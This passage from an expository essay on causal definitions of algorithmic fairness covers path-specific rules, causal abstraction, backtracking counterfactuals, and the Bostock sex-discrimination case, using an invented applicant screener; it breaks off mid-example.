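Nabi and Shpitser explain when a person can count as having a trait along one causal path but not along another. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Someone who wears a nicotine patch gets the nicotine without the smoke, so they can count as a smoker along one path and a non-smoker along the other. Changing the name on an application does something similar for group membership. The reader responds as if the applicant belonged to group 0, while the applicant's mark is still that of a member of group 1.

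Other nested counterfactuals cannot be repaired this way. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities. Those opportunities affect test scores through how well prepared applicants are, and also by another path, for instance through coaching for the test. The college allows influence through preparation and forbids the other path. To apply the rule to a Black applicant, we calculate her preparation from the opportunities she had, and her test score partly from those she would have had if she were white. No one could have had both sets of opportunities, so the calculation doesn't describe a possible person. We could replace "opportunities" with two variables, teaching and test coaching, and change only the coaching. The calculation would then describe a possible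 person, but only if the two really can vary separately. That assumption is harder to defend on a thick view of race, where worse schooling may be part of the category.

The extra modularity is easy to get inside software, where the owner can test any name with any mark. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that without access to the model's workings, nobody can confirm that a direct effect is absent, because each person's decision is visible under only one category. Paths that run through childhood and school are much harder to separate, even in thought. Estimating their effects is harder still, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), for example, aims for a range of possible values instead of a single figure.

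### When a fair policy becomes a lottery

Even a clear path rule may have consequences that its authors don't want. Nilforoshan and colleagues suppose that the college sees only each applicant's race and test score, and has a limited number of places. Everyone with an opinion on its policy wants to admit people who will graduate. Some also want a more diverse class, and give extra weight λ to applicants from a disadvantaged group, here group 1. The value of admitting someone with features x is then

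$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot 1[\text{group } 1], \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

where the last factor is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy, with the same limit on places, does better by the standards of every such person, however much or little they care about diversity.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The result covers counterfactual fairness, since that criterion forbids all paths. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare, like drawing exactly one half when picking a random number between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that people agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.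 It also assumes that applicants' actual and counterfactual values vary smoothly instead of bunching at a few levels.

They illustrated this with a simulation of 100,000 applicants in which group 1 had, on average, fewer educational opportunities and lower test scores. Under both counterfactual fairness and the path rule about test scores, the best permitted policy was to admit every applicant with the same probability. Another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

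A second theorem explains the lottery. It assumes that there are finitely many combinations of features, that the rule compares people who look identical to the college, and that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the best chance of admission, the rule requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group must also have that highest chance. Repeating the argument in the other direction shows that everyone in both groups has the same chance. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

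The invented screener avoids this result because each member of group 1 lost exactly ten points, so the score Q + 10A restores those points and still differs between applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect real effects of race to vary from person to person. They add that the first theorem usually covers the versions by Nabi and Shpitser and by Zhang and Bareinboim, which compare broader groups of people, but the second does not.

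The first of these results depends on measuring policies only by graduation and diversity, but someone who thinks it wrong to let race count in a certain way will accept some loss of both, as people do with most moral prohibitions. Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer to choose policies by their expected outcomes, including diversity, but this gives up on forbidding an influence as such.

The lottery is harder to accept, because the college wanted to remove only the unfair part of the test score. It loses the fair part too, because it sees only a single number that mixes the two. If it could observe preparation itself, which the forbidden path doesn't affect, it could select on that. Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, try to produce such a feature from medical images. A disease may be more common in one sex, so they allow sex to influence a diagnosis through the disease but not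 through anything else in the image. They train one network to mask the image until a second network, given the diagnosis, can no longer predict the patient's sex. They prove that if the masking succeeds completely, the forbidden effect is zero, and the diagnostic model can still use what remains.

A rule against name penalties needs no such technique. The mark doesn't lie on the forbidden path, so the screener may invite the applicants with the highest marks. If only marks predict performance, neither theorem counts against that policy, because someone who cared only about performance would choose it too.

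## Replies that change the causal model: abstraction and backtracking

Signal tests and path rules both place race in the same causal diagram as names and schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that no such diagram can be right if names and schooling are part of race. Two newer proposals accept much of this view of social categories and change the causal model. *Causal abstraction* treats a category as a summary of lower-level features, so changing the category means changing some of those features. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps every causal law and supposes that a fact was different because the background conditions that led to it were different.

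### The bird that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues explain abstraction with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Both explanations are true, but they belong to different causal models. The cause in the low-level model is the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise, while the cause in the high-level model is just red or blue.

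An *alignment*, written τ, is a function that maps the low-level model's values to the high-level model's. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. An alignment proves little by itself, because one exists between any two causal models. The high-level model is a good summary only if it has *causal consistency*, meaning that all low-level ways of making a given high-level change have the same effect.

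To check this, we make a low-level change I, such as repainting the crimson object cyan, and translate the result into high-level terms. We then translate the change itself into "from red to blue" and make it in the high-level model. The two results have to agree:

$$\tau(P^{I}_{\text{low}}) = P^{\tau(I)}_{\text{high}}$$

The left side is the translated distribution of outcomes after the low-level change, and the right side is the distribution of outcomes after the translated change. The summary passes for the trained bird, because the bird stops pecking when any shade of blue replaces any shade of red. If the trainer had rewarded the bird only for pecking at crimson, the summary would fail, because painting a blue object red would make the bird peck if the paint was crimson but not if it was scarlet.

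### Race and its parts in separate models

Turning a red object blue necessarily changes its shade, so a causal diagram with an arrow from "red" to "crimson" violates modularity in the same way as one that contains both race and its constituents. Mossé and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that all the relevant variables must go into one causal model, which they call the Single-Level Assumption.

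The abstraction reply uses two models. The low-level model contains features such as name, school and dress. The high-level model contains race and the outcome, and can also contain causes and effects of race, but not the constituents of race. Modularity has to hold only within each model. Changing someone's race still means changing some of its constituents, but the alignment between the two models represents that relation, so no causal arrow has to represent it.

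"Had this applicant been a woman" then means "had the applicant's low-level features been different, so that the alignment counted the applicant as a woman". Changing one feature is usually not enough. Mossé and colleagues imagine someone who has identified as a man but takes the name Anne, adopts the pronouns "she" and "her", starts wearing skirts and make-up, and enrols at a women's college. This person has plausibly changed gender, though perhaps no single step would have been enough.

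Any theory of the category, thin or thick, can supply the alignment. Someone who includes ancestry still has to answer Holland's objection about identity.

Abstraction also gives experimenters more freedom. Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to job interviews, both in skirts, to find out whether employers treat a gender-nonconforming man worse than a conforming woman. In a single-level model, holding dress fixed implies that dress isn't part of gender. That assumption is odd here, because the experiment depends on people expecting men and women to dress differently. With two models, the experimenter can treat dress as part of gender and still hold it fixed.

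The proposal assumes that someone could, in principle, list the features that make up the category. One might object that race, class and gender constitute one another and don't rest on anything more basic. Mossé and colleagues answer that a researcher could treat gender as a summary of race in one context and race as a summary of gender in another. Social categories also depend on relations between people and on patterns that reinforce themselves over time, but standard causal models describe individuals and allow no loops. Mossé's *Research Statement* describes a companion paper, *Causal Models for Social Constructions*, that addresses these difficulties.

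### When the ways of changing group have different effects

Suppose the invented screener reads both the name and the school on each application. It takes off five points for a name common in group 1 and two points for a school whose students are mostly from group 1. An applicant with a mark of 64 and both cues scores 57, three points below the threshold.

| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
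| Nothing | 57 | No invitation |
| The name | 62 | Invitation |
| The school | 59 | No invitation |
| Both | 64 | Invitation |

Suppose also that the alignment counts an application as group 1 only if the name and the school both point to group 1. All three changes then turn a group 1 application into a group 0 application, so they are the same change at the high level, but they add five, two and seven points. "The effect of group" therefore has no single value, and whether the applicant gets an invitation depends on the change. Consistency would hold if the screener subtracted seven points only when both cues pointed to group 1, because each change would then give a score of 64.

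Mossé and colleagues raise the same problem for real résumés. A researcher could replace "Jamal" with "Greg", or replace Howard, a historically Black university, with Harvard. Both changes alter the race that a reader would probably infer, but an employer might care far more about the university than the name. Even among names, replacing "Maurice", which Bertrand and Mullainathan left out of their experiment, would probably have had less effect than replacing "Jamal". Someone who treats race as a summary of its pieces would have to count these differences as a failure of consistency.

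A different alignment can sometimes restore consistency. If applications with mixed cues belong to neither group, only changing both cues counts as a change of group, and the effect is always seven points. If the name alone determines the group, the effect is five or seven points, depending on the school. Our applicant is invited either way, but an applicant with a mark of 61 would score 59 or 61. The verdict therefore depends on the alignment, which has to come from a theory of what the category is.

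A category may not have one exact alignment. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, notes that social scientists often leave their variables vague on purpose. Beckers responds to the proposal to treat social constructs as causes by abstraction, and suggests using a partial abstraction while keeping some vagueness. One way to do this would be to leave mixed applications without a group.

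Mossé and colleagues also relax the condition itself. An alignment is approximately consistent if, for every low-level change I,

$$D\left(\tau(P^{I}_{\text{low}}),\ P^{\tau(I)}_{\text{high}}\right) < \varepsilon$$

where D measures the distance between two distributions and ε is the error we are willing to accept. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice of D is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

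Suppose the marks of group 1 applicants are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 55 to 74, and all of them have both cues. The screener invites 40% of them. Changing all their names would raise this to 65%, changing their schools to 50%, and changing both to 75%. The high-level model allows only one figure for group 0, so the best compromise is 62.5%, which is off by up to 12.5 percentage points. Whether race or group "has an effect" in the high-level sense then depends on whether we can accept an error of that size.

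We also have to decide how to combine the separate effects into one. For the applicant with a mark of 64, the mean of five, two and seven points is about 4.7, the geometric mean is about 4.1 and the maximum is seven. Mossé and colleagues point out that even the ordinary mean isn't neutral, because it assumes that the average experience is what matters. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that to understand sex discrimination we should look at the experience of especially marginalised women, namely Black women. Someone who agrees with her might prefer the maximum.

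Once these choices are made, Mossé and colleagues think that whether race can serve as a cause is largely an empirical question. The answer depends on whether the many low-level differences that we group together as a difference of race have similar effects. Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough. An alignment might also work for one employer but fail across a whole labour market. Mossé reports that social scientists are now using the framework to test for discrimination in real data sets.

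Consistency matters less for a ban than for a measurement. If several ways of changing group lead to different decisions, they can't all match the actual decision, so at least one constituent of the category influenced it. A screener that ignores both names and schools is automatically consistent, because changing either has no effect. A rule could therefore require the decision to stay the same under every change that the alignment counts as a change of group, and nobody would need to calculate a single effect of group. But on a thick view, the constituents may include education, which employers are usually allowed to consider. Whoever writes the rule would then have to specify which constituents it covers.

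### Discrimination by attribute and by norm

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish discrimination by attribute from discrimination by the norms that constitute the category. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is a woman discriminates by attribute. Suppose another employer hires men and women equally but dismisses anyone who doesn't dress the way people expect their sex to dress. The norms about dress then cause the worse treatment. If we compared a conventionally dressed woman with a conventionally dressed man, we would find no difference in treatment and miss the influence of the norms.

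A later draft of the paper drops this distinction but discusses a similar problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court found sex discrimination, because the employer would have kept a woman attracted to men. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

If the high-level variable has only the values "man" and "woman", it isn't consistent for this employer, because replacing the man with a woman may or may not save the job, depending on whom she is attracted to. Mossé and colleagues describe an alternative with four values, which separates men and women who conform to gender norms from those who don't. Being attracted to men is then part of being a gender-nonconforming man, so a change in his sexual orientation is a change in his gender in this broader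 sense. The four-value version is likely to be more consistent, because it doesn't group together people whom the employer treats very differently.

The dissenters could reply that the law forbids discrimination because of sex, not because of gender nonconformity. Better consistency doesn't refute them, since a category can predict an employer's behaviour well without being the one the law protects. Someone writing a new rule can avoid the dispute by naming both the attribute and the norms.

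### Changing the background instead of the laws

An intervention breaks a causal law. In the original screener, N = A, so names always match groups. When a tester gives a member of group 1 a name from group 0, that equation no longer holds for the application. In a deterministic model, the laws and the background conditions fix everything that happens, so for anything to have been different, either a law would have had to fail or the background would have had to be different. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the background. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) worked out the mathematics of this approach in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*.

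The original screener's first applicant belongs to group 1 and has a mark of 62 and a score of 57. What would the score have been if this applicant had had a name common in group 0? If we answer by intervention, we change only the name, and the score is 62. If we answer by backtracking, we keep N = A true, so the applicant must have belonged to group 0, and the mark and score would both have been 72.

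Often several different backgrounds would do. Suppose parents sometimes choose a name from the other group. The applicant's parents might have had other tastes, which gives a score of 62, or the family might have belonged to group 0, which gives 72. Von Kügelgen and colleagues handle this with a probability for each alternative background u* given the actual background u. One version makes backgrounds less probable the further they are from the actual one:

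$$P_B(u^* \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\{-d(u^*, u)\}$$

Here d is a measure of distance, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we count a change in the parents' taste as much smaller than a change of group, the answer is close to 62. If we count it as much larger, the answer is close to 72. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss what a reasonable measure should look like but leave the choice open, so the meaning of "had the applicant belonged to the other group" still depends on which measure we choose.

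Some suppositions also have no solution. If names always match groups, no background produces a member of group 1 with a group 0 name. An audit study creates such an application, so we would need an intervention to describe it.

Backtracking can't tell influence from correlation, which is a more serious difficulty for forbidden-influence rules. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that two causal models give the same backtracking answers whenever they produce the same outcomes from every set of background conditions, even if their arrows run in different directions. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, a company hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. If everyone without higher education is religious and no one with it is, backtracking implies that a rejected applicant who hadn't been religious would have had higher education and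 received an offer. Religion then appears to matter even though the company ignores it. An intervention on religion gives the correct answer, that the applicant would still have been rejected.

Psychologists have found that people use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the supposed event. Most didn't backtrack when asked directly about its effects. A rule about whether race affected a decision concerns effects, so most readers would probably not give it a backtracking reading. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two kinds of counterfactual suit different tasks, and they don't propose to replace interventions.

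### Fairness tests that leave the group as it is

Backtracking from "had this applicant been of another race" would still require imagining the applicant with another race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) avoids this by keeping the protected category, such as race, fixed and supposing a different decision. The question is then what other differences in the person would have explained that decision.

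Their example is an employer who hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Under an intervention that moves an unqualified minority applicant into the majority, the applicant gets the job. Bynum and colleagues instead leave the applicant in the minority and ask what could have led to an offer. Only better qualifications could, whereas majority applicants get offers regardless of their qualifications. The minority therefore has less *opportunity*, and an unqualified member needs more *effort*. Effort here is the distance between a person's actual features and those that would have changed the decision.

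The original screener uses marks and names but not schools, and requires a score of 60. Because of the name penalty, members of group 1 need a mark of 65 to be invited, while members of group 0 need 60. We can measure effort as the number of extra marks a person needs.

| Question | First applicant (mark 62) | Second applicant (mark 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: score with a group 0 name | 62, invitation | 55, no invitation |
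| Intervention: score in group 0, with all consequences | 72, invitation | 65, invitation |
| Backtracking: extra marks needed, staying in group 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Backtracking: extra marks needed by a member of group 0 with the same mark | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows show the name penalty without changing anyone's group or name. The comparison doesn't assume that group could change while everything else stayed the same, so Bynum and colleagues don't have to assume modularity. They do assume that an applicant's mark could have been different while their group stayed the same. On a very thick view of race, this may fail for some features, but it is much easier to accept than a change of race because members of the same group visibly differ in their marks.

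The tester must also decide which features a person could have changed, how difficult each change is and which of them count as opportunities. The requirements differ by five points if we measure opportunity in marks. But if we measure it in U, the background factor behind the marks, members of group 1 need 15 and members of group 0 need 0, because the ten points lost before applying now count too. The same disagreement separates the name-only test from counterfactual fairness.

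Their formal criterion compares more than the minimum requirement. For every decision y* and every pair of groups g and g′, it requires

$$P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^*=y^*, G=g) = P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^*=y^*, G=g')$$

where S* stands for the features that count as opportunities. In words, the people who would get a given decision must have the same spread of those features in each group. For the employer who hires the whole majority, half of the comparison is missing, because under that policy no majority applicant could get a rejection.

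The choice of S can also make the criterion impossible to meet. Suppose the screener invites people by coin flip instead of by score. Invited members of group 1 would still have marks ten points lower on average than invited members of group 0, so the coin flip fails if S is the mark. If S is U, the coin flip and the score Q + 10A both pass, but the score Q fails. Counterfactual fairness gives the same three results.

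Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in data. They simulated job applications in which age-related circumstances had affected one of two qualifications. No predictor satisfied an individual version of the criterion when they counted that qualification as an opportunity, but when they didn't count it as one, a predictor that avoided it and other age-related information could easily satisfy the criterion. They also tested four predictors, including a random one and one that met the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, on 5,000 of the law students whose records Kusner and colleagues had used. None passed when the entrance exam score counted as an opportunity.

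Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases would require changing whatever produced the imbalance. That may be a good reason to spend more on schools. But no feature of an applicant influences a coin flip, so a criterion that a coin flip fails measures unequal opportunity in society, not a forbidden influence on the decision.

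## Whether facts alone can settle what must change along with the category

All the replies so far require someone to decide what else changes when the category changes. An experimenter chooses which signals to swap, whoever writes a path rule chooses the paths, and an alignment between race and its constituents has to come from a theory of race. If facts about society and the decision-maker settled these choices, writing a forbidden-influence rule would be a scientific task. The US Supreme Court split over such a choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), although the justices agreed about how the employers would have treated everyone concerned.

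### One man and two women

The Court decided three cases together. Gerald Bostock had lost a county job in Georgia after joining a gay softball league, and Donald Zarda had lost a job as a skydiving instructor after mentioning that he was gay. A funeral home had dismissed Aimee Stephens after she announced that she would start dressing as a woman at work. The employers didn't dispute that they had dismissed the three for being gay or transgender, but argued that this wasn't discrimination "because of sex".

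The test from *Manhart* (1978) is whether a person's treatment would have been different but for that person's sex. In that case, a Los Angeles city department charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. If an employer dismisses gay employees of both sexes, the answer depends on which woman we compare with a dismissed man.

| Employee | Attracted to | Attracted to own sex? | Outcome |
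|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Loses job |
| Woman | Men | No | Keeps job |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Loses job |
| Man | Women | No | Keeps job |

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a six-justice majority, compared the first two rows, where the employer tolerates attraction to men in the woman but not in the man. He also imagined an employee who brings a wife to the office party. Under the employer's policy, whether that employee is fired depends on the employee's sex.

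Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, added the other two rows. He argued that the dismissed employees share an attraction to their own sex, rather than a sex or an attraction to men or to women. Moving from the first row to the second therefore changes both the employee's sex and the employee's sexual orientation. He also said that an employer could refuse to hire gay people without learning any applicant's sex. Gorsuch answered that an employer discriminates if it rejects everyone who ticks a single "Black or Catholic" box on an application form, even if it never learns which of the two an applicant is.

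Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate dissent opened with the question "Who decides?" He thought Congress should. He also thought that in ordinary speech people distinguish discrimination against gay people from sex discrimination.

More facts about the employers would not have helped. A person's sex, the sex they are attracted to, and whether the two match are three features, but any two of them determine the third. Changing a person's sex therefore means changing one of the other two features, so an instruction to change only their sex can't be carried out literally.

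Software testers can run into the same problem. Suppose a lender's program reads the applicant's sex, the partner's sex, and whether they are a same-sex couple. A tester who changes only the applicant's sex creates a contradictory record, and the result is little evidence of how the program treats real couples.

Averages can also hide the effect of sex in such a case. If we hold attraction fixed, the man loses the job and the woman keeps it in the first pair of rows, and the reverse happens in the second. With equal weight on both pairs, the average effect of sex is zero, even though sex decides the outcome for everyone. Gorsuch similarly argued that an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine has discriminated twice.

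The dispute continued after *Bostock*, when the Court considered SB1, a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria. A boy may take testosterone for delayed puberty, while a girl may not take it to live as a boy. The patient's sex seems to matter if we hold the drug fixed, but not if we hold the purpose of the treatment fixed. According to *Philosophical Malpractice* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the majority rejected the claim of sex discrimination, while three dissenting justices and 21 members of Yale's philosophy department accepted it.

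### Two actors in skirts

An experiment that sends a man and a woman to job interviews, both in skirts, raises the question of whether clothing should change along with sex. If employers reject the man more often, researchers who hold clothing fixed will find an effect of sex. An employer who only enforces conventional dress could object that the researchers should have compared a man in a suit with a woman in a skirt.

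The researchers can hold either the skirt or conformity fixed, but not both. Mossé and colleagues call the choice among such changes the "intervention identification problem".

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman criticised the test in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* before the Court had ruled, although they wanted the employees to win and two of them had submitted a brief on that side. The employees' lawyer, Pamela Karlan, had described two workers, a man and a woman, who each say they married their partner Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. The employers' lawyers replied that the man should be compared with a woman in a same-sex relationship.

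Dembroff and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing *individual* features, such as attraction to men, from *relational* features, such as sexual orientation. If we change the employee's sex but hold a relational feature fixed, the employee still departs from what people expect of their sex. But the Court had to decide whether an employer may punish that departure. Dembroff and colleagues conclude that each side's counterfactual expresses what that side already thought wrongful.

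They also accuse American conservatives of switching between the two comparisons. In cases about sex, conservatives prefer the broader comparison, because a narrow one that changes only physical features would rule out separate bathrooms. In cases about race, they prefer the narrow comparison, which rules out affirmative action.

Dembroff and colleagues would replace the test with what they call social explanation. When Gideon won't let Oona watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, the explanation is what people expect of children, not her age as such. A court should similarly ask what people expect of each sex, whether those expectations explain the employer's decision, and whether acting on them is wrong. This approach would identify discrimination by an employer who fires both men and women for being emotive and caring because he looks down on "effeminate" qualities, even though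 changing an employee's sex would not change his decision.

The last example is another reason for a rule to cover norms as well as sex itself, but it doesn't show that the counterfactuals lack truth values. Dembroff and colleagues call them "inherently indeterminate" as to whether an act is discrimination, but each could still have a definite answer once someone spells it out. Both sides in *Bostock* could fill in the whole table. Dembroff and colleagues even recommend such comparisons to find out which behaviours people judge differently in men and women. Their own method also ends with a moral judgement about which expectations the law should disrupt.

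### Could a better causal model have decided the case?

Someone might reply that the judges disagreed because none of them had a proper causal model. Such a model would list the effects of sex, and everything on the list would change when sex was changed. Counterfactual fairness works this way.

Sex affects which sex people are attracted to, so we can try this on Bostock. Suppose that 3% of people of each sex are attracted to their own sex. In one model, a background factor makes anyone who has it attracted to their own sex. As a woman, Bostock would have been attracted to women and would still have lost the job. In another model, people of each sex are ranked by their attraction to men, and the top 3% of men and the top 97% of women are attracted to men. Bostock is in the top 3%, so as a woman with the same rank, Bostock would have been attracted to men and would have kept the job. Both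 models predict the same number of gay and straight people of each sex.

Biologists may one day find out which model is closer to the truth, but that discovery seems unlikely to change whether the dismissal was lawful. Neither side of the Court relied on any theory of how sexual orientation develops. So even if facts settle what would have changed in Bostock's life, they don't settle which change matters for the rule.

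### Values choose the question, facts answer it

According to Weinberger, whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. Once we have answered it, a causal test can show whether the signal affected a decision. Mossé and colleagues similarly hold that people can dispute an alignment on moral grounds and then test what follows from it.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, makes the division mathematically precise. A prosecutor reads a file containing a person's race z, which is 1 for Black and 0 for white, and other features v, such as neighbourhood and criminal record. Write y(z, v) for the prosecutor's response, averaged over all the prosecutors in the study. The *all-else-equal effect* gives both races the same other features:

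$$\text{AEE} = \sum_{v} \left[y(1, v) - y(0, v)\right]\rho(v)$$

Here ρ(v) is the weight that the researcher puts on each combination of features. The *all-else-within-race effect* instead gives each race its own weights, q₁ and q₀, to match the features that are common in that group:

$$\text{AEWR} = \sum_{v} y(1, v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_{v} y(0, v)\,q_0(v)$$

Mixed effects hold some features fixed and let others vary with race. For example, the American Institute of Medicine excludes differences in care that reflect clinical need or patients' preferences from its definition of racial disparities. Researchers who follow this definition hold health fixed but let income differ between racial groups.

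Leavitt proves that a single randomised experiment can estimate all of these effects, provided that every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file and that every relevant kind of file occurs. Researchers choose the effect on moral or theoretical grounds, but they don't use those grounds to estimate it. Leavitt illustrates this with an experiment by Zárate and colleagues on political campaigns in Spanish. When both effects are calculated from the same voters' answers, the all-else-equal effect gives no sign that Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates, while the within-race effect shows that they do.

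The invented screener shows why the choice matters for a rule. The all-else-equal effect of group is −5 points, the name penalty alone. The within-group effect is −15 because it also includes the ten-point gap in marks. If the builders delete the name penalty, the two effects become 0 and −10.

For one screener, with weights that match its actual applicants, the within-group effect equals the difference between the groups' average scores. If we measure invitations instead of scores, requiring this effect to be zero amounts to demographic parity, which doesn't protect individual applicants. Leavitt is right that the effect is causal, because it compares how the same decision-maker would respond to different files, but it is a poor way to define a forbidden influence on individual decisions.

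*Bostock* also requires a choice that comes before any of these, about which other features to hold fixed. Leavitt's method needs every value of the category to be compatible with every combination of those features. For race, Leavitt defends this by treating membership as a matter of actual or presumed descent. In *Bostock*, the list of other features can include attraction to men or attraction to one's own sex, but not both, so there are two all-else-equal effects, one for each list. Leavitt leaves the choice of list to the researcher, and the judges disagreed about it.

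### Comparisons with unusual people

Holding other features equal can mean comparing people who are hard to find. Leavitt discusses a French experiment in which Adida and colleagues (2010) sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin, some apparently Muslim and some apparently Christian. Fewer employers would have responded positively to the Muslim applicant. But the French public debate is mostly about Muslims from North African families and Christians from European ones, and the experiment included neither.

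Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's white suspect in a mostly Black neighbourhood is a similar case. Leavitt answers that such a person is "atypical, not ill-defined", because an unexpected white suspect is still white. The unusual comparison still has a drawback when two groups live in mostly different neighbourhoods, because no shared set of weights represents both groups well. A researcher who gives both the same weights must either study the few places where they overlap or put weight on people who are rare in one group.

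This is a serious problem for measuring how much discrimination French Muslims face, but it matters less for a rule about individual decisions. A white applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood is entitled to the rule's protection like anyone else, so a penalty found in that comparison is a real violation.

Trusting a test that finds no penalty is risky. If neither of two Senegalese applications mentions Arabic, the test can't detect a screener that marks down Arabic speakers. Testers could add Arabic to one application, but they would first have to decide that the rule on religion covers a penalty for Arabic.

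### Do values enter the causal claim itself?

The philosopher Lily Hu goes further than Weinberger and Leavitt. In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu argues that for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends on moral and political matters. She therefore rejects the common view that causal relations are wholly natural and have no moral content. Her argument centres on a puzzle about how researchers use audit studies to find out whether race or sex made a difference.

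Hu had already questioned what audit studies measure in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020). The argument there runs as follows:

1. Two researchers can agree about how race affects wages and still report different direct effects, if only one of them draws the steering of racial groups into different jobs as a separate step.
2. Researchers can go on adding steps, such as neighbourhood poverty or family criminal history, until no direct effect remains. If discrimination is the direct effect of race, it has then vanished too.
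3. To know where to stop, they need to know which factors are distinct from race. They can't define discrimination as whatever effect is left over, because that depends on the diagram. Defining it as racial hostility doesn't help either, since an audit study by itself would show only hostility to people called Jamal.
4. Audit studies seem to avoid the problem by making applicants equal. But researchers equalise résumés, not favourite colours or pets, because they think people with equal résumés should get equal treatment.
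5. A moral view about who counts as similar is therefore built into the effect that the study measures.

The first step fits Leavitt's position at least as well as Hu's. The two researchers could agree about what would happen to wages under every change either can describe. They disagree about which result to call the direct effect of race, so their values affect what they choose to measure but not the answer they get once they have chosen.

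Audits that use written applications need less moral judgement than the fourth step implies. The two applications are identical except for the name, and neither mentions pets. Researchers need more moral judgement when they use records of real people, because they can't make the people identical and must choose which features to match.

To reach the stronger conclusion, Hu also needs the premise that no value-free fact determines what belongs to race. If what belongs to race depends partly on which social arrangements are unjust, then so does the truth of "race caused this rejection." This view is possible, especially for someone who already thinks that social practices are part of race. In a 2025 paper on sex discrimination, also listed on PhilPeople, Hu argues that attempts to settle whether sex was the cause end up begging the question. *Bostock* fits this description well, because nobody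 could say that sex caused the dismissal without first deciding to hold attraction to men fixed.

Philosophers also debate whether causation in general depends on norms. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to single out an event as a cause if it broke a norm. McDonald argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that an analysis without norms is nevertheless better supported. If McDonald is right, Hu can't rely on causation being normative in general. The narrower claim about race and sex might still hold, because it rests on what those categories are.

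Some assumptions that Hu criticises are partly factual. In the LPE Project's *Law Liberation and Causal Inference*, Hu objects to the assumption that race affects whom the police stop but not whether the encounter turns violent. Evidence could show that this is false. Hu also questions the assumption that officers' suspicion is separable from race. It is less clear what evidence could show that the two are separable, because that depends on what we count as a response to race.

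In the abstract of the talk *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) asks how two people of different races could be "otherwise equal" if social differences define race. Hu looks for an answer that preserves causal research on race, and hasn't concluded that causal claims about race are meaningless.

### Incoherent or incomplete?

Suppose Hu is right about the word "race". A council that sets a speed limit has to weigh children's safety against drivers' time, but once it has posted the limit, whether a driver broke it is a question of fact. The same is true of a rule that a new name must not change the invented screener's score. Whoever writes the rule holds the mark fixed because they think an employer may consider it. A critic can call the rule too weak, or deny that it captures racial discrimination, but the original screener still breaks it, because a new name changes the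 score by five points.

A rule that depends on a value judgement is therefore incomplete until someone writes the judgement down, but it isn't incoherent. "Sex must not affect dismissals" doesn't settle the first row of the table until we choose to hold fixed either attraction to men or attraction to one's own sex. A rule that requires both to stay fixed while sex changes is incoherent, and its author has to drop one requirement.

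If a rule is incomplete, people can choose the comparison after they know which verdict they want. Courts at least publish their reasons, but a company that tests its own software could try several comparisons in private and report the one it passed. It is therefore better to write down, before any test, what changes and what stays fixed, in words that a tester can apply. For example, "hold the mark fixed" is better than "hold legitimate qualifications fixed", which leaves the tester to decide which qualifications are legitimate.

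The author of a rule isn't always free to choose what changes along with the category. After *Bostock*, an American employer discriminates by sex if its screener rejects gay applicants of both sexes, even if the developer compared gay men only with gay women and found no difference.

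## Whether the counterfactuals can be estimated from data

Once a rule's author has specified what changes and what stays fixed, the counterfactual has a definite answer, but it may be impossible to find. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a causal model can specify a counterfactual that no available experiment can measure. This happens even with one cause and one outcome.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

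Let A be a person's group, 0 or 1, and Y the decision, with 1 for an invitation. Let U be a fair coin, tossed for each person independently of group, that stands for everything else about them. Compare two models:

- Constant model: Y = U
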